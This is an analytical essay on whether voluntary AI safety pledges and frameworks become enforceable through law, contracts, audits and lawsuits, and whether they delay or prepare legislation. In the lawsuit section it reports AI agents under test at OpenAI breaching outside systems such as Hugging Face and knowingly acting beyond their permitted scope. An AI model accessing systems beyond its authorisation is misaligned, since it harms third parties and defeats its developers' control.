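A company has a considerable advantage when it is accused of breaking a rule it wrote, because much depends on the wording. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a programming model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it required the safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

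Duties under EU law depend less on what a company chooses to promise, because the AI Act itself requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act.

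The EU's AI Office has since sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny. Legal experts disagree about whether the act applies to those incidents.

### Negligence and the *T.J. Hooper*

In March 1928 two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges along the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the storm warnings. The owner argued that most tugs didn't carry radios. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand rejected this defence, writing that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

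American courts therefore generally treat industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. In a later case, Hand suggested that a company is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Under this test, a developer that skips a $40 million safeguard against an expected yearly harm of $100 million is negligent even if all its competitors skip it too.

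Voluntary commitments can help a plaintiff in such a case. If most developers have promised to test for a danger, a company that didn't test will struggle to argue that nobody could have expected it to. FAR.AI's comparison of jailbreak defences would also be useful evidence, since some developers already had defences that others lacked. OpenAI is arguably in a worse position over the Hugging Face breach than the tug owner was, because it had monitoring software and wasn't running it on those tests.

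A company's own policy can also be evidence, but courts are often reluctant to treat it as the legal standard, since that would penalise companies for aiming above the minimum. The plaintiff must also prove that the careless act caused the harm, which is difficult if an attacker could have used another developer's model. Many American courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, the kind most cyberattacks cause.

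### Contracts that import a standard

A single sentence in a contract can make a voluntary standard binding. A bank might require its AI supplier to hold a particular certificate, report incidents within 24 hours and allow an annual inspection. If the supplier doesn't comply, the bank can end the contract or claim damages, whether or not any legislature has acted.

Many corporate software buyers already insist on SOC 2, an examination of a supplier's security controls under standards set by the American accountants' institute, the AICPA. *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* (Desai, 2026) describes a new service that combines SOC 2 with the AIUC-1 certificate for AI agents and retests the agents every quarter. Nuclear utilities went further by making membership of their inspection body, INPO, a condition of insurance.

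This route has the same weakness as other market pressure, because each party bargains for its own interests. A bank has little reason to pay someone to test whether a model could help make a biological weapon. Some buyers, like the Pentagon, demand weaker limits.

### The lawsuits against developers

On 29 September 2026, the day companies signed the Accord, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Duball calls this a class action, but *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) describes a single organisation suing on its own behalf for an injunction. LASST isn't asking for damages. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

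LASST's argument has several steps, which Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a private plaintiff sue over a business practice that violates some other law.
2. The other law here is the state's computer crime statute, which prohibits knowingly accessing a computer without permission.
3. OpenAI can't blame its agents, because since January 2026 a defendant may not argue that an AI "autonomously caused the harm".
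4. LASST can sue because its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the breach instead of doing other work.

The fourth step is more plausible than it sounds. In 2023 California's Supreme Court let a medical association sue under the same law because it had diverted staff time to deal with an insurer's conduct.

The second step looks harder, because LASST has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly. It alleges that employees either knew about the access or were wilfully blind to it. LASST says in its complaint that on 5 July OpenAI took offline a software tool that the agents had compromised, then resumed testing two days later. It also cites a finding that some agents recognised in their written reasoning that they were outside their permitted scope. It is unclear whether a court would attribute an AI agent's reasoning to the company. The rule about autonomous AI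 doesn't settle this, because it removes one defence but doesn't prove what anyone at OpenAI knew.

In a far more ambitious suit, filed on 12 November, Public Citizen and three other non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). They also rely on the Unfair Competition Law and on having diverted their own resources. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. The plaintiffs also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance.

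The plaintiffs rely heavily on executives' own warnings, such as Dario Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". Such statements can help show that a company knew about a danger, but not that creating it was illegal. To grant the request, a judge would also have to decide how dangerous future models will be and who may build them. California courts can decline cases under this law that would require them to do a regulator's work. An order against a specific practice, such as testing hacking agents without monitoring, seems much more achievable than a freeze on the whole industry.

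| Case | Started | What the plaintiff or agency wants | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic | Summer 2026 | Documents and testimony | Testimony demanded on 26 October |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | June 2026 | No new models without outside oversight, among other things | Request pending in mid-November |
| LASST v. OpenAI | 29 September 2026 | An injunction against unauthorised access | OpenAI denies the claims |
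| Eight states v. OpenAI | 14 October 2026 | To hold it liable for allegedly misleading users, including children, about safety | Complaint filed |
| Four non-profits v. five developers | 12 November 2026 | A halt to new frontier models | No ruling or response by 13 November |

Both non-profit lawsuits seek to apply general law directly to what developers do, without relying on a voluntary promise. If this approach worked, the promises would matter less.

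### Did frameworks change when the law took effect?

The EU's duties for the most capable models began on 2 August 2025, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. If legal backing strengthens private promises, companies should have published or promised more around those dates.

| What companies published | Before | After | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies with a safety framework | 12 in March 2025, by METR's count | 12 in December 2025 | The EU requires companies to give frameworks to the AI Office, so new ones may be private |
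| xAI's documents | A draft framework; Grok 4 released in July 2025 without a safety report | A final framework and a Grok 4 report in August 2025 | Public criticism and an overdue promise |
| Average score for transparency about models | 58 out of 100 in 2024 | 40 in December 2025 | New questions and new companies in the index |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | In force since 2023 | Withdrawn in February 2026 | Competition, which was Anthropic's stated reason |
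| Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 | None | Published in December 2025 | Very little, since the company wrote it for this law |

xAI provides the best evidence that the EU's law mattered. It signed the code's safety chapter and published its overdue framework within weeks. But researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticised xAI in July for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, so embarrassment might have been enough.

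The number of published frameworks suggests that the law had a smaller effect. Most of the companies counted had published by February 2025 to meet the deadline they accepted at the Seoul summit, and the EU's duties had added no others by December. But some developers probably prepared for the law early. If so, part of its effect would appear in the count from before the duties applied.

The scores that Stelling and colleagues gave the frameworks date from just before SB 53 took effect. Scoring the current documents the same way would show whether companies now promise more, but not whether they test their models more carefully. The Hugging Face breach took place after both laws were in force, at a company with a published framework.

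### Who may audit under the Accord?

The six signatories of the Accord are supposed to hire an outside auditor or evaluator by 31 December 2026. Desai points out that the text doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An accounting firm, a cybersecurity company or a small group of AI researchers could do the job under this wording, and they would probably examine quite different things.

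Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells such assessments, so she would benefit from rules that favour established firms, but her criteria are sensible. An auditor shouldn't assess controls that it helped design. It should disclose its business ties before starting, use defined criteria, have access to enough evidence and be free to report bad news. Its report should also state what it didn't examine, because a developer could otherwise present a narrow test as approval of the whole company.

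Even an auditor who meets these criteria has a conflict of interest if the developer pays for the audit and can hire someone else next year. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by someone in the industry, warns that careless auditors can undercut careful ones. A developer could also try several auditors and publish only the best result. If its controls were weak and each of five auditors independently had a 30 per cent chance of approving them, it would have an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one approval.

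An experiment in India suggests that changing who chooses and pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. Industrial plants in Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly divided 473 plants between this system and a new one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants then reduced their emissions.

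The experiment changed several rules at once, so it can't show which one mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the safety of a model, so an AI auditor's work would be harder to recheck. But a central fund and random assignment would be cheap for six large companies, and the Accord requires neither. Unpaid evaluators, such as the researchers who investigated OpenAI's models after the breach, take no fees from the company but still depend on it for access.

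### Should governments license private regulators?

Hadfield proposes a more thorough solution. She argues that current AI governance is undemocratic, because private companies and standards bodies decide how much risk the public should accept. She also considers it technically weak, because governments don't know enough to write detailed tests and there is no settled science to guide them.

Under her proposal with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the government sets an outcome, for example that an AI model must not make it easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Private regulators compete to design tests and rules that achieve this outcome. Each needs a government licence, which it keeps only if its methods work. Developers must choose one of these regulators and follow its rules.

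The Accord's auditor answers to the company's board, whereas the private regulator in Hadfield's plan also answers to the government and can lose its whole business if it is too lenient. Hadfield would also penalise commercial buyers who use a frontier model missing from her proposed government register. Officials could then quickly cut off a model's sales by suspending its registration, without having to pursue every user.

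Critics can reasonably object that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Credit ratings are a discouraging precedent. American authorities recognised a few rating agencies, but the banks that sold mortgage securities chose among them and paid them. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities to which it had given its highest rating in 2006. Recognition did little good because the authorities weren't effectively checking the ratings.

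The government would find it even harder to check outcomes in AI. Suppose one private regulator's clients have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a more lenient regulator's clients have a 1-in-100 chance. After ten years, the first has a 99 per cent chance of a clean record and the second has a 90 per cent chance. Officials who waited for results would probably see no difference, although the second regulator's clients are ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe in any year. Officials would need to rerun tests and investigate near misses instead, which requires much of the expertise that Hadfield says governments lack.

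Capture is also likely in such a small market. A regulator with only three or four frontier developers as clients can't easily afford to lose one, and it would hire many of its experts from the same companies. Random assignment would reduce shopping, as it did in Gujarat, but it would also weaken the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. As a compromise, developers could choose their regulator while a public body repeats a random sample of the regulator's tests. This would cost much less than having the government do all the testing.

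### Will developers promise less?

Making promises enforceable gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. Suppose a specific safety promise brings a developer $5 million in extra business, and the developer has a 10 per cent chance of breaking it by accident. If the fine is $1 million, the developer can expect to pay $100,000 on average, so the promise is still worth making. If the fine is $100 million, the average rises to $10 million, and the developer is better off saying something vague.

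Large fines therefore work best when the law also sets a minimum standard that a company can't avoid by promising less. The EU does this to some extent by requiring providers to reduce systemic risks. California mainly specifies which subjects a framework must cover and lets the company decide how strict to make it. California's fines are too small to deter a frontier developer from making promises or to make it keep expensive ones.

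There is little evidence so far that legal enforcement is leading companies to weaken their promises. When Anthropic published its compliance framework for SB 53, it kept its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. This gives its lawyers a reason to limit the compliance framework to promises the company can easily keep. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause from the voluntary policy in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. But it had started to loosen that policy in 2024, and Stelling and colleagues found vague wording throughout the industry before California could fine companies for violating their frameworks.

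Lawsuits may also make developers less candid about risk. The non-profits in the November case quote executives who admitted that AI could be catastrophic, and a cautious lawyer would now advise those executives to say less. SB 53 partly counteracts this by requiring developers to publish assessments of catastrophic risk for new models.

Online privacy went through a similar stage. In the late 1990s the FTC began acting against websites that broke their privacy policies, but a site without a policy had made no promise for the FTC to enforce. California closed that gap in 2004 by requiring commercial websites that collect personal information to post a policy, though a company could still comply with one that promised users very little.

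## Do voluntary pledges delay legislation or prepare it?

California's 2004 privacy law turned something many websites already did voluntarily into a legal duty. A pledge can also hinder legislation if it convinces lawmakers or campaigners that they don't need a law. California and New York based their frontier AI statutes on the safety frameworks that companies were already publishing. Congress has passed no comparable law in the three years since the first White House commitments, but much of the opposition in Congress predates the Accord that officials now cite.

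### How a small pledge can stop a larger law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, set out a theory of how voluntary action by companies can crowd out legislation. People who want a law have to organise, learn about the issue and lobby. If companies voluntarily do enough, the added benefit of a law is no longer worth that effort. Citizens are then better off without the law, and nobody campaigns for it.

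Suppose a law would give the public a benefit worth 100 and cost companies 60, while a campaign for the law would cost 30. The companies first decide how much of the benefit, *v*, to deliver voluntarily. A campaign that succeeds with probability *p* then gains the public *p* × (100 − *v*) on average, so it is worth running only if that gain is more than 30. Companies can prevent the campaign by delivering 100 − 30/*p*.

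| Chance that the campaign succeeds | Public's average net gain from campaigning if companies do nothing | Voluntary benefit that stops the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 70 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 |

If the companies' costs rise in proportion to the benefits, a pledge that delivers benefits of 40 costs them 24. A campaign with an even chance of producing a law would cost them 30 on average, so they prefer the pledge. If the chance of a law falls to 30 per cent, they don't need to offer anything.

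Maxwell and his co-authors found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals. Companies cut their releases when the threat of regulation grew, as measured by membership of conservation groups. That measure is indirect, since a rise in membership could also mean that customers and employees cared more about pollution.

The public does no worse in this example, and sometimes does better. At even odds it gets 40 from the pledge, compared with an average of 20 from campaigning. But that depends on people knowing what the pledge is worth. If companies promise 40 and deliver 10, nobody campaigns and the public gets 10 instead of 20. This is a serious problem for AI, because for nearly half of the White House promises that researchers checked, outsiders couldn't tell whether companies had kept them.

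The public can also lose if the pledge doesn't last. A legislature has to vote to repeal a law, but Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause by revising a company document. By the time a company withdraws a pledge, the campaigners may have moved on to another issue. Potential campaigners may also ignore harm to others, such as people abroad whose hospitals an attacker could target with AI's help.

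In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon (2000) models agreements in which a government gives companies modest technical help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. In the model, a government may turn to these weak agreements because political opposition has already ruled out anything stronger. Earlier theories instead treated them as a cheap way to pre-empt regulation.

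Both theories can explain a case where companies make a modest pledge and no law passes. To choose between them, one has to know whether a law had a realistic chance of passing before the companies made the pledge.

### Do people want less regulation after a pledge?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested the theory for environmental rules through experiments with voters, activists reached through the conservation group Audubon, and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

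The finding about officials is especially relevant because a pledge could affect legislation even if the public never hears of it. But responses in an experiment may not predict votes in Congress, where lobbying and party loyalty also matter. People may also react differently to AI, which is newer to them than pollution.

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) sets out the competing hypothesis that public support for a law rises after companies adopt the practice it would require. One plausible reason is that a practice already in use looks affordable, which makes it harder for the remaining companies to call a legal requirement unworkable.

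Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the Accord, so if the result for industry-wide programmes carries over to AI, the Accord should weaken support for a law less than an agreement across the whole industry would. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that he wanted something "the whole industry could come to".

### Did the Accord stop a federal law?

According to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), the Accord began with a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Stan adds that the two sat together at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then discussed possible principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the White House lunch on 29 September, while Huang gathered support among the guests. Politico confirmed the account with five people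 familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

The Speaker has great influence over which bills the House votes on, so it is reasonable to suspect that the companies hoped to avoid legislation. Pressure for a law was growing. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

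Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were discussing a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), negotiators also wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe models, and the draft would have overridden state AI laws. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were separately pressing for a vote on their own bill.

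But on 16 September *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for passing a law before the November elections as "essentially shut". The Accord can't have been the cause, because this was before the state dinner. A day earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported that Congress had no consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation. On the morning of the White House lunch, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the negotiations had stalled.

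Later that day Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

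Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Under this procedure one objection blocks a bill, so we can't infer how a majority would have voted. Cruz said the bill gave too much power to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of different state laws, and described AI as a race with China. None of these reasons depends on the industry's promises. He was still working with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on another bill about catastrophic AI risk.

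The White House released the Accord after Cruz objected. If it had crowded out a law, some legislators who wanted one should have lost interest in the following weeks. Democrats showed little sign of this. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that they were still planning legislation in early December. The Accord may have had more effect on undecided Republicans, whose private views are harder to establish.

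### Officials who point to self-policing

After the lunch, reporters asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves. Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." He told Semafor that "there should be tremendous self-regulation" (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). These remarks are weak evidence that voluntary pledges crowd out legislation, because Trump already opposed regulation. His administration had asked Congress in March to override state laws on AI development.

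Johnson is a more plausible case. Some House Democrats had asked him to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. After the lunch, he praised the industry's "robust internal controls and layers of internal and external review" and promised that Congress would keep deliberating, but did not commit to any legislation. He might have refused the Democrats' request without the Accord too, but the Accord gave him a better public reason to refuse.

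Others treated the industry's promises as a starting point for legislation. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, suggested finding out which "self-imposed regs" companies thought they could work under, perhaps with some form of certification. He expected this to help state legislatures. The Accord's text also allows for a later law.

### Spending against state laws

Some companies and investors have opposed AI laws much more directly. In August 2025 a political group called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in commitments, mainly to support candidates who prefer a light national framework to separate state rules. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who later signed the Accord for his company. The group's first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was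 running for Congress. Meta set up its own political groups and committed tens of millions of dollars to them.

The industry is divided, though. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Political spending and voluntary pledges are different tactics, but they can reinforce each other. In the example above, opposition spending might raise the cost of a campaign with even odds of success from 30 to 45. The voluntary benefit needed to prevent the campaign would then fall from 40 to 10. A company that spends heavily against legislation can therefore prevent a campaign with a much weaker pledge.

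### How company promises became legal duties

The companies that made the 2023 commitments presented them as temporary. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* says the promises were designed to "advance a generative AI legal and policy regime", and that companies intended them to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. A company could dispute which of its promises have expired under that wording, because California's SB 53 covers safety frameworks and incidents but not, for example, the labeling of AI-generated images.

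The commitments did lead to binding federal rules for a while. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress had never written the requirement into law.

The route was more successful in California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to hire independent auditors every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed or criticised it. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later signed the milder SB 53. Legislators noted in the bill's findings that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not every company's reporting was consistent or sufficient.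 Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would formalise what it and several competitors already did.

Large developers already had voluntary safety frameworks, so they could not easily claim that California's SB 53 was unworkable. But legislators settled for requiring roughly what the leading companies already did, and dropped the audits in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul's changes to New York's RAISE Act similarly brought it closer to California's law.

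In Europe, the decision to legislate came before the voluntary pledges. The European Parliament voted for duties on the models behind products like ChatGPT in June 2023, a month before the White House commitments and three months before Anthropic published the first safety framework. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing these duties with self-regulation through codes of conduct, initially without penalties, but negotiators agreed on binding duties in December. Company practice influenced the details later, when the experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice asked each signatory for a safety framework much like the ones companies had promised in Seoul.

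| Place | Order of events | Account that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Opposition blocked bills, then companies signed the Accord | Lyon's: the pledge was what remained possible, though it also gives officials a reason to wait |
| California and New York | Companies published frameworks, then legislators required them | Preparation, at the price of weaker duties than SB 1047 proposed |
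| European Union | Parliament backed binding duties, then companies published frameworks | Preparation of the details, but not of the decision to legislate |

### What the companies now ask for

Several frontier developers say they would rather have some law than none, contrary to what the theory of crowding out assumes. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five of them.

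| Company | Government role before a release | Outside checks | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency that can test models and block those with a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent assessors, possibly assigned at random | Should stand unless a federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's proposal |
| OpenAI | Testing by CAISI, the existing federal centre; doesn't address whether it could stop a release | Independent audits, which every state law should require | A bridge to a national standard |
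| Google | Developers certify their own models to a new body that industry funds and government supervises | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process | No explicit position on overriding them |
| Microsoft (2023) | A licence to deploy a powerful model, and licences for the data centres that train them | Testing as part of licensing | Its president, Brad Smith, has criticised the current patchwork |
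| Meta | No review before release; companies would share partly trained models and staff with the government | Doesn't mention external audits | No position listed |

Only Anthropic and Microsoft clearly want the government to have the power to keep a model off the market, and Microsoft's proposal is three years old. Google's plan would require paperwork from developers but would not give officials discretion to refuse a release. Meta argues that a delay of "even a month" could make the United States lose its lead.

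Meta fits the theory that voluntary pledges crowd out legislation better than the other companies. Zuckerberg drafted an Accord that includes an outside auditor, yet his policy statement doesn't ask lawmakers to require one. Meta has also spent money opposing state rules. This is consistent with a strategy of offering voluntarily what the company doesn't want the law to require. However, Zuckerberg described the Accord as "a start", and he may think that companies can adapt an agreement faster than Congress can amend a statute.

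A company that already pays for safety tests has good reason to want a law, because its competitors would then have to pay too. But a company risks little by calling for regulation that Congress is unlikely to pass, so support for a particular bill is better evidence that it wants a law. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI was the most supportive of the Senate Commerce Committee talks. The draft under discussion would have bound OpenAI to a duty of care, but it would also have freed the company from state AI laws. Anthropic would accept a federal override of state laws only if the new law were at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal, which would be harder for Congress to achieve.

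PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes the companies' warnings that month as running into "political intransigence". Companies were asking for rules and politicians were declining to write them, which is nearly the opposite of voluntary pledges crowding out legislation.

The politics have since changed. In early October, *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress, and Democrats won the November elections. On 3 December, the Accord's signatories and the administration agreed on the first deadlines for carrying it out, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Maxwell and his co-authors would expect companies to offer more as a law becomes more likely. The timing is consistent with this, but the administration also had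 its own reasons to show progress before the new Congress meets in January.
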